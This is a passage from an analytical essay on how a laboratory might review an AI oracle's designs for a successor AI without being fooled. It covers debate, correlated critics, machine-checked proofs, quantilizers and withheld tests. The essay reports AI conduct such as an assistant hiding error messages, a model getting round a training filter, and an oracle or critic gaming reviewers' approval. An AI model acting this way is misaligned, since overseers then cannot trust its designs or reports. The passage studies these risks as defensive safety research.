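Training on a fragile argument can therefore require a very large number of debates. Suppose each claim breaks into ten subclaims over five levels, so that the argument rests on 100,000 basic claims. If ρ is 4, training needs roughly 4⁵ debates, or about 1,000, to produce a useful signal. If all the claims must be true, ρ is 10 and training needs roughly 100,000 debates, about one for each basic claim. The protocol prevents a dishonest prover from winning reliably with such an argument, but it gives an honest prover little practical benefit. A panel that relied on the protocol might have to reject some sound specifications.

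The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so developers could not use that method. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, although an estimator might need far less computing in practice. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected by changing the definition of stability.

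For the laboratory, the most doubtful assumption may be that people can judge the final claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors as an open problem. A debate about a successor might end with the claim that a safeguard which worked in a small model will also work at full power. This claim is short and easy to understand, but the panel may have no safe way to check it.

### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

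A laboratory could also use several critics in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three critics each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to all three, and that each critic independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% of flaws, but together they miss

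0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

Adding 100 more critics of this kind would only reduce the figure to 20%.

The same problem can defeat an attempt to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a later catch. Applied to two critics, the formula is

estimated total = (flaws the first critic found × flaws the second critic found) ÷ flaws both found

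Suppose a specification has 100 flaws and the two critics have the shared blind spot described above. Each finds 70 flaws on average, and about 61 of these are found by both, so together they find about 79. The formula estimates a total of 80, which suggests that only one flaw remains. In fact about 21 remain, and 20 of them are in the blind spot, where adding similar critics would not find them.

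Software engineers faced this problem long before AI critics existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

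The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Four of the students' programs made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss common misconceptions. This would be another case of a check leaving in place the flaws it cannot detect. However, they did not test this explanation, and they also considered that some parts of the problem might be harder than others.

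Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. They had originally concluded that extra versions may help less than the assumption of independence predicts, but are not useless. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have again begun to experiment with many versions of the same program, now that language models have made code much cheaper to write.

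Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more than models from different ones, and more accurate models agreed more even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

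Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. A critic from another company should therefore be better than a copy of the oracle, but it may still share many of the oracle's errors.

One advantage of using the same model as oracle and critic is that the critic can draw on everything the oracle has learned. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write and criticise summaries, so it should have been able to point out any mistake it could recognise. However, their measurements suggest that models could recognise some poor answers without explaining what was wrong with them.

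### Using a critic after training or during it

A critic may work better on designs that were not selected to satisfy it. A laboratory can train its oracle without the critic and use the critic only on the finished specification, though the critic will still miss whatever it would ordinarily miss. If the laboratory instead rewards designs that survive the critic during training, satisfying the critic becomes part of the search's objective, as Armstrong argued for any added check.

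Suppose the oracle initially produces 500 sound designs and 500 flawed ones. The critic catches 95% of one group of 300 flawed designs and 65% of another group of 190, but always misses the flaws in the remaining ten. It never rejects a sound design. After each round, the laboratory trains the oracle to imitate the designs that passed, and the training works perfectly.

| Rounds of training with the critic | Flawed share of the oracle's designs | Share of flawed designs the critic catches |
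|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | 15% | 63% |
| 3 | 4% | 29% |
| 10 | 2% | Almost none |

Ten rounds of training with the critic reduce the share of flawed designs to 2%, while a single review of the original designs would leave 15%. But the critic is now almost useless as a final check, because it cannot detect nearly all of the remaining flaws. The 82% success rate measured before training no longer applies. The laboratory would need to test the critic again on designs from the trained oracle, or keep another critic out of training to use as a check.

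As with any added check, continued training could still eventually make the oracle worse if the panel slightly prefers designs with the undetectable flaws.

The experiments by Saunders, McAleese and Ebadian and their colleagues tested critics on existing summaries, programs and research designs, not on designs trained to satisfy those critics, so they did not measure this effect. The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closer because their model learned to get around a filter they applied during training.

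### Does it help to improve the critic as well?

The laboratory could keep retraining its critic as the oracle learns to avoid objections. The theory of prover-estimator debate gives some support for this, because its proof fixes the prover's strategy first and then constructs an estimator for that strategy. The proof doesn't guarantee that an estimator that worked against an earlier version of the oracle will work against a later one.

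Some evidence also suggests that critics can keep up with the models they review. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own answers improved faster. The pattern was less clear on their artificial tasks, such as arithmetic and alphabetising words. They trained the models on human examples and did not know whether the result would hold if both the author and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

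How much adversarial review helps depends largely on whether the panel can tell when an objection is right. If the critic finds a bug and supplies a failing test, the engineers can confirm the problem and reward the critic. Suppose instead the critic objects that the successor needs an extra stage of training to be safe at full power. If the engineers cannot tell whether this is true, a correct objection may earn no more reward than a false one that sounds equally plausible. The critic could then learn to persuade the panel, much as the models in the experiments by Wen and colleagues learned to defend wrong answers. The oracle could challenge a false objection, but the panel would still have to decide which of them was right.

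Planting flaws avoids part of this problem, because whoever plants a flaw knows what it is. OpenAI asked CriticGPT's contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. It updated this critic twice, so the contractors had to look for new weaknesses. A laboratory could ask its engineers to do the same with specifications, then train the critic on the flaws it missed. However, people can plant only flaws they understand, and McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes language models make naturally.

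A better critic also helps less if it improves only on flaws other reviewers can already see. In the three-critic example, suppose training halves the share of visible flaws that each critic misses, from 12.5% to 6.25%. Each critic's overall miss rate falls from 30% to 25%, but the share of flaws that all three miss falls only from 20.2% to 20.0%.

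## Can a design be built from parts that reviewers can check?

A critic's objection helps only if the panel can tell whether it is right. The laboratory could rely less on the panel's judgement by asking the oracle for a design made of components, each with a statement of what it must do and a test or proof that it does so. This would replace a single specification for a successor AI, which the panel accepts or rejects as a whole. Debate also breaks a claim into smaller ones, but it follows only the claim in dispute, whereas this approach requires the oracle to support every component.

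One component might be the program that removes private records from the training data. Another might be the barrier that stops the successor from contacting outside computers. If the barrier failed its test, reviewers would reject it even if the overview of the whole design impressed them.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

The calendar program that treated every fourth year as a leap year passed review because the tests stopped before 2100. Suppose the reviewers had instead written a specification requiring that, for every year y, the program answer yes exactly when y is divisible by 4 and is either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. A proof that the program meets this specification must cover every year, whereas a test covers only particular years. No such proof exists for the faulty program because its answer for 2100 is wrong.

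Now suppose the oracle submits a program that answers yes if y is divisible by 16, or if y is divisible by 4 but not by 25. This looks like a mistake, since neither 16 nor 25 appears in the specification. The proof has two cases:

- If 25 does not divide y, then 100 does not either, so the program and the specification both say yes exactly when 4 divides y.
- If 25 divides y, both say yes exactly when 400 divides y, because 16 and 25 have no common factor.

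The author writes these steps in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check them. The checker tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. If it accepts the proof, the program meets the specification for every year, even if no reviewer understands why.

For this component, it therefore doesn't matter what the author's motives are, how persuasive the author is, or how many attempts were discarded. In the earlier formula for repeated selection, the approval rate for programs that violate the specification is zero, so they cannot become more common relative to sound programs, however many rounds there are.

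The panel still has to trust the specification. Britain used an older calendar until 1752, and 1700 was a leap year there, so a historian who applied the proven program to British records would get the wrong answer for 1700. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on open mathematical problems, trusts any solution that passes Lean's checks as long as the problem statement is formalised correctly. It used AI to formalise 18 of the 68 statements in one collection, and warns that they may contain errors.

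The panel also has to trust the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the computer that runs it, and has to make sure that the proof is about the right statement. The blogger gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using dedicated tools to compare each proof with them. The laboratory's oracle could then write the proof of a component but could not quietly change the statement it has to prove.

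### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

A large release of AI-written mathematics shows the difference such proofs make. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

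OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A reader can easily overlook a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof checker would reject any step that the wrong sign made invalid.

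Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Another mathematician, Alex Townsend, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a release from August that was closer to this, in which OpenAI published ten results that all had machine-checkable proofs.

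These reports do not give separate error rates for results with and without Lean proofs. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a result may lack a Lean proof because it is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 results are correct, and a company tries to formalise all 100. If it succeeds with 42 of the correct results and none of the wrong ones, 17% of the results without Lean proofs are wrong, compared with 10% of the original 100. A panel should therefore trust a component less if it knows the oracle tried and failed to prove it than if the oracle never tried.

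A correct proof can also be of little use. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found only seven relevant. An oracle could likewise give the panel correct proofs of properties that don't affect whether the successor is safe.

### When the proof and the explanation differ

A machine-checked proof may not confirm a design's explanation, even if readers assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it passed although the argument was wrong.

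They found similar differences in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. This probably does not undermine the main result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

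The difference may not matter for a component that engineers never alter. But if they reuse an intermediate claim from the oracle's explanation in another component, the proof may not cover that claim.

### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

Software engineers have more experience with the flaws that remain after part of a system has been proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof that its central protocol, the rules by which the computers coordinate, worked correctly. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

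| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and other resources | 11 | A server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| Specifications | 2 | One specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that every program had passed if the prover crashed |
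| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs but found none. Such bugs are common in ordinary systems. The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four mature systems without proofs. They caution against comparing total bug counts, because those systems had many more features and users.

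Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. Verdi's proof was correct but did not cover memory use, and code generated from the verified program itself ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

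The bug in IronFleet's specification is especially relevant to selection. IronFleet ignored duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then built a tool that changes code at random. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that disabled the safeguard and still passed verification.

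A blind search can therefore find a gap in a specification even if nothing in it is meant to exploit one. The experiment is weaker evidence that an ordinary search would do so, because the researchers already knew about this gap and told the tool which functions to change. Also, selection would favour removing the safeguard only if doing so brought some advantage, such as faster code. IronFleet's developers said they had known that the specification did not cover duplicate requests.

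### Fifty sound parts can make an unsound design

Good components do not guarantee a good design. If a specification has 50 parts and each is independently sound with probability 99%, the probability that all are sound is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To be 99% sure that all 50 parts are sound, the panel would need to be about 99.98% sure of each one. But the parts may not be independent, especially if one oracle wrote them all. When each part is 99% likely to be sound, the probability that all 50 are sound could be as high as 99%, if they always fail together, or as low as 50%, if no two ever fail together.

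Proofs can greatly raise the chance that every part of a design is sound. If each of 50 parts is independently sound with probability 99%, the chance that all of them are sound is 61%. If 40 of the parts have proofs that are practically certain to be right, that chance rises to 90%.

Even then, the parts may combine badly. One component might pause the successor's training within a second of a safety alarm, as its specification requires. Another might restart any job that has been idle for a minute, also as required. Together they would resume training about a minute after the alarm, even if nobody had dealt with its cause. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs. If each pair independently had a 99.9% chance of being compatible, the chance that all of them were compatible would be only 29%.

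Engineers can reduce this risk by listing each component's assumptions about the others and proving that the others meet them. In the example, the first component's assumptions would include that nothing else restarts the job, and the proof for the whole design would fail. This works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. Chapar's problem with duplicated messages arose because one part relied on something that another did not provide.

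### Flaws in the unchecked remainder

If the laboratory accepts only designs whose proofs pass, any remaining flaws must be in what the proofs do not cover: the specifications, the assumptions about the environment, the tools or the connections between parts. Strict ordinary review also leaves mostly hidden flaws, but here the panel knows where to look for them.

Requiring proofs can still be a large improvement. Suppose there are 1,000 designs, of which 300 have a flaw in a component that a proof would cover, 60 have a flaw elsewhere and 640 are sound. The requirement removes the 300. The remaining flaws are all in parts that the proofs don't cover, but the share of flawed designs has fallen from 36% to just under 9%.

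The panel also has less to read. With 1,000 hours to review a design of 50,000 lines, a panel that had to read everything could spend 72 seconds on each line. If only 500 lines lie outside the proofs, it can spend two hours on each of those. If this closer study catches four fifths of the remaining flaws, fewer than 2% of the accepted designs would have a flaw.

Fonseca and colleagues found that the components responsible for the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. They built a set of tests for these components that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. These results suggest that concentrating on a small remainder is practical. However, they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the results do not show how well the tests would detect new ones.

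The gain depends on keeping the remainder small. An oracle that learns from the panel's verdicts may move difficult work out of the components that need proofs, or write specifications that are too easy to satisfy. A specification that requires the barrier to "return an answer" would be simple to prove and almost worthless. Human developers write overly weak specifications by accident. In Chapar, a check in a sample program repeated a condition the program had already tested, so it could never fail.

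One defence is for the panel to write the specifications before it sees any designs. It can also deliberately damage a component and check whether the proof still passes, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. If the checker still accepts the proof after the panel disables the barrier, the specification is too weak.

For a successor AI, the parts left without proofs may still carry much of the risk. The training code and the barrier may have precise specifications, but the trained network is also a component, and the panel worries most about its behaviour in new situations. Proofs for every other part would free the panel to study the network more closely, but would not help it decide what to look for.

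### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to the behaviour of AI systems themselves, through a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

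Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that there are none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers could study the bridges that fell, whereas developers may not get a second try with a very powerful AI.

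The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 1,000 steps, this is 99% if ε is one in 100,000, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. Even so, people might not be able to read those models. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models of human behaviour, and suggest proving that the AI is safe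 for a range of things people might do. The assumption is more likely to hold if the range is wider, but the proof is then harder to find.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce. OpenAI says formalising and checking its Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. But nobody has a precise statement for most of an AI's behaviour, as there is for a theorem about fluids. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

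More recently, *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a machine-checked guarantee about the boundary around an AI, rather than about the network's behaviour. The guarantee holds for every action the AI can output, so it does not depend on what the AI has learned or what its goals are. It does depend on the specification of the boundary, and on an assumption that the modelled events match what happens outside the program. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from mismatches of this general kind.

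### Nobody has an agreed formula for "does not deceive"

A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and the properties people care about most are hard to state precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and has disputed borderline cases. They consider requiring an AI never to give advice it believes is harmful, but proving this would take a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. A rule against lying has similar problems.

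Defining deception as asserting something one believes to be false would miss the installation assistant that Lang and colleagues described, which hid error messages without having to say anything untrue. Applying this definition would also require a way to read beliefs. A broader definition could cover anything that leaves the reader with a false belief, but it would require a model of the reader and would count an honest report as deceptive if the reader misunderstood it.

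Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make progress without a complete definition. A specification could use a neural network to recognise a concept such as harm. The proof would then show only that the AI avoids what the network classifies as harmful, and a search for designs that pass could favour those that pass because of the network's mistakes. Alternatively, an AI could write the specification in small pieces for people to audit. But if the oracle writes the definition of deception, selecting for the panel's approval may favour definitions whose gaps the panel cannot see. A definition much shorter than the design would still help, because the panel could give each line far more attention.

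The laboratory could also prove a simpler property that limits the damage from deception. For example, it could prove that the successor can affect the world only through messages that people read. A successor that may send only "yes" or "no" has few ways to mislead anyone but is not very useful. If it may write a long report or design another AI, the proof still holds, but the panel must again judge whether what it reads is sound.

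## Does it help to select less hard, or to withhold some checks?

The laboratory still depends on its panel's judgement for the parts of a design that no proof covers. It can put less strain on that judgement by selecting less hard. It can also hide some tests from the oracle and leave them out of the choice of design, so that their results are still informative at the end.

### Accepting the first design that is good enough

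Armstrong's answer to marketing worlds was to stop looking for the best-scoring world. If people choose at random among all the worlds they find acceptable, the few that score extremely high by exploiting the inspectors have no advantage over the many that are merely good. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world the search finds, and Armstrong preferred this to limiting the number of candidates.

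The rule works well against rare flaws. Suppose one specification in a million has a hidden flaw and also impresses the panel more than any sound one. Choosing the panel's favorite of a million specifications would select such a specification 63% of the time. If the panel instead approves 18% of specifications and the laboratory builds the first one approved, the chance is about one in 180,000.

Accepting the first approved design does much less against common flaws. If the oracle writes two sound designs for every one with hidden flaws, and the panel approves both kinds at the same rate, the first approved design is only twice as likely to be sound as flawed. The rule also loses its advantage if the panel keeps raising its standard, because when only one design in a million is good enough, accepting the first is much the same as searching for the best.

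A laboratory that uses numerical scores could cap them, so that every specification above a certain mark counts as equally good. Kwa and colleagues note that this can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But capping can also distort the goal if true value is heavy-tailed, as a trader's profits are.

### Fewer candidates or a shorter menu

Armstrong also considered searching only 1,000 random worlds, which would probably include no siren or marketing worlds, but probably no good ones either. He guessed that finding good worlds would require searching at least a trillion. An oracle's designs should be far better than random, so the laboratory may need only a few.

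A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how few can be best. A model gives one of three answers. Two are common (49% each), with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a misleading feature gives it the highest score. Best-of-n would have these results:

| Answers compared | Chance that the misleading answer wins | Average true acceptability |
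|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Comparing four answers is best here, and comparing 19 is no better than taking the first. If the misleading answer made up 20% of the base distribution, even a set of four answers would include it 59% of the time.

Selecting less hard can also help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* examines a version of best-of-n that usually picks a high-scoring candidate but sometimes picks a lower one. In its experiments, this method avoided much of the decline in quality when it was well tuned. But the tuning requires examples with true scores, and the laboratory has no true scores for hidden flaws.

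Armstrong's third remedy was to restrict the options. If people make 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AIs, they choose among 2^25 (about 33 million) futures. He thought such a small set was unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided that none of the AIs was optimizing for the inspectors' approval. He also thought the set was likely to contain an acceptable world, because the decisions matter.

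The laboratory's engineers could similarly write 25 yes-or-no questions about the successor, such as whether to include an expensive stage of safety training, and ask the oracle for the best combination. This menu would have more than 33 million combinations, which is far fewer than all possible specifications, but if one in a million had a flaw that made it look best, the menu would still contain about 34 of them. Using a menu protects the engineers mainly because they write options they understand. If one option is a component that the oracle designed, half the combinations include it, along with any hidden flaws it has.

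### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, sets a precise limit on how hard to select. It ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the top tenth when q = 10%.

This rule can make no option more than 1/q times as common as it was in the base distribution. It follows that

expected harm ≤ expected harm of the base distribution ÷ q

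The bound holds even if every harmful design ranks at the top. The next table assumes that 0.1% of the oracle's designs are harmful and that all harmful designs do equal damage. The last column uses the earlier model in which values and errors are independent and normal, and half of the variation in the panel's scores is error.

| Fraction q | Largest possible chance of a harmful design | Average true value |
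|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.4 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average value from 1.2 to 1.9, but also raises the upper limit on the chance of harm tenfold. The actual chance would stay at 0.1% if harmful designs scored no better than others.

Best-of-10 has the same worst-case factor of ten but is less efficient. If scores are normally distributed, its winner averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random design from the top 10% averages about 1.75. MIRI reports Taylor's more general result that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of worst-case limit. The improvement takes more reviewing time, because the laboratory might have to score 1,000 designs and pick at random from the best 100. In the three-answer example, a random choice from the top half has an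 average acceptability of 0.88, which is higher than best-of-n achieves with any number of candidates, but a random choice from the top 2% always gives the misleading answer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is probably fine, but selecting as hard as possible may leave only bad ones to choose from. The paper also raises the questions of where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. Lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure.

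The laboratory would need a good answer to these questions, because the bound only limits the share of harmful designs relative to their share in the base. If earlier training on approval has raised that base share from 0.1% to 5%, the limit for q = 10% rises from 1% to 50%. The panel would get no warning if the flaws were hidden. If the oracle is trained to imitate each round's selected designs, the limits multiply. After three rounds at q = 10%, a type of design could be up to 1,000 times as common as at the start.

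One precaution is to draw designs from a copy of the oracle made before any training on approval, although that copy may be a worse designer. MIRI suggests sampling from a distribution based on what people are likely to do. But people have written few specifications for very capable AIs, so a model of human designs would have little to learn from. MIRI also says quantilizers behave poorly when typical actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, as typical designs for a powerful successor may.

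Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and a design made of parts can have a similar problem. If the laboratory picks each of five components separately from the top 10% of options for that component, some combinations could become 100,000 times as common. A harmful combination that occurs once in a million designs could then occur up to 10% of the time. If the laboratory instead picks whole designs from the top 10%, any combination becomes at most ten times as common.

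The successor's own behaviour is also a concern. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build another quantilizer. MIRI is somewhat more hopeful, because a quantilizer may avoid handing decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. The laboratory's bound can include harm that a successor does later, but only if harmful successors are rare among the oracle's original designs.

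An online overview, *Quantilization*, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called training one an open problem. A laboratory that only wants to choose between an oracle's answers doesn't need to train a quantilizer. It can rank a batch of answers and use a random number generator to pick one from the top. This also reduces the risk, raised on Arbital, that a powerful search will exploit a loophole in the definition of mild optimization. The oracle can't influence the random draw, but the panel can still undo the restraint by rejecting the result and drawing again.

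### Keeping a test in reserve

A withheld check is a test whose results are never used to train the oracle or choose among its designs. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a story to explain why training on a test is damaging. Someone who needs a French speaker asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob, who also needs a French speaker, instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to whoever first says a particular sentence in French. Anyone can now look up the translation, so passing no longer shows that someone speaks French.

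Using a test to select candidates does less damage than training on it, because selection doesn't change the candidates themselves. But it still makes the test less useful. If the laboratory rejects every specification that fails a simulation, rerunning the simulation on the rest won't reveal what it missed. The engineers need another test to measure that.

The laboratory can still act on a withheld check, for example by abandoning the whole project if its chosen design fails. But if it responds to a failure by asking for another design, the check begins to select designs. Using one test can also make similar tests less useful. If the oracle has trained on one set of simulations, a withheld set that differs only in its random numbers is much less informative than a different kind of test.

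Accuracy also limits how much a reserved test can help. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a case in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The drawback of withholding a good test is that the oracle cannot learn from it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others when withheld. In the earlier example, training with the critic removed most of the flawed designs but left the critic almost useless as a final check. A laboratory with two good tests that detect flaws in different ways could train on one and withhold the other.

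### How reuse wears out a test

Statisticians face the same problem with holdout data, which they set aside to check conclusions drawn from other data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who reuses a holdout set. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half in the holdout set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

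The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both halves of the data, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the holdout set. The reported accuracy was over 63%. Some useless attributes had matched the labels by luck, and the analyst had used the same holdout set to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

A designer can exploit such luck only if it learns something about the test. Dwork and colleagues show that k bits of feedback can multiply the probability of a misleading result by up to 2^k. Suppose a test made of random cases has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly passing any design fixed in advance. If the panel sends the oracle ten bits of feedback, enough to distinguish about 1,000 different objections, the upper limit on that chance rises to about 1% for the next design, and after 20 bits there is no guarantee.

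Telling the oracle only "rejected" is much safer. If the laboratory stops at the first pass, the feedback before each new attempt is always the same series of rejections. The chance of a wrong pass is then at most the original chance times the number of attempts, or one in 10,000 after ten attempts.

Dwork and colleagues also designed ways to reuse a holdout set. One compares each result on the training data with its holdout equivalent. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst receives the holdout figure with random noise added, and the difference counts toward a fixed limit. In their experiment, this prevented the false 63% result, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes really predicted the label.

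A second method returns only pass or fail. Its guarantee allows up to roughly

τ²n ÷ ln m

failures, where n is the number of holdout cases, τ is the acceptable error and m is the number of questions. With 10,000 cases, an error of five percentage points and 100 questions, it allows about five failures. With 1,000 cases, it does not allow even one. The guarantee is cautious, but a laboratory with a few dozen withheld tests should expect to get very little reuse from them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method that covers more kinds of hypothesis, and notes that the earlier approach can handle bad hypotheses only up to about the square of the holdout's size.

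All of this protects against luck in the choice of test cases, but not against a flaw that no test case of this kind could reveal, such as one that appears only at full power.

### Why rejected designs should stay on the record

A pass is weaker evidence when many attempts failed before it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score of their preferred one. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that developers could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models. Readers who saw only the published score could not correct for this.

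Failures can also reveal that an oracle is worse than the laboratory thought. Suppose a check passes every sound design and catches 90% of flawed ones. The laboratory thinks it equally likely that its oracle is good, with 20% of its designs flawed, or hopeless, with all of them flawed. It tests independent designs until one passes:

| First design to pass | Chance that it is flawed |
|---|---|
| First | 13% |
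| Second | 39% |
| Third | 76% |
| Fourth | 94% |

The check is equally accurate every time, but a good oracle rarely fails three times in a row, while a hopeless one usually does. An engineer who sees only that the fourth design passed might estimate the chance of a flaw at 13%, when it is actually 94%. The record should therefore include every draft, even those that engineers discarded informally and those from other versions of the oracle.

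### Estimating how many flaws reviewers missed

The laboratory can measure its panel's detection rate by planting known flaws in specifications without telling the reviewers where they are. If the panel finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is about 80%. If it also finds 12 flaws that nobody planted, there were probably about 15 of these (12 ÷ 0.8), so it missed about three.

Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the panel's detection rate. If the panel finds 16, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which would mean it missed between one and nine real flaws. Even if it found all 20, it could still be missing 14% of flaws of the same kind.

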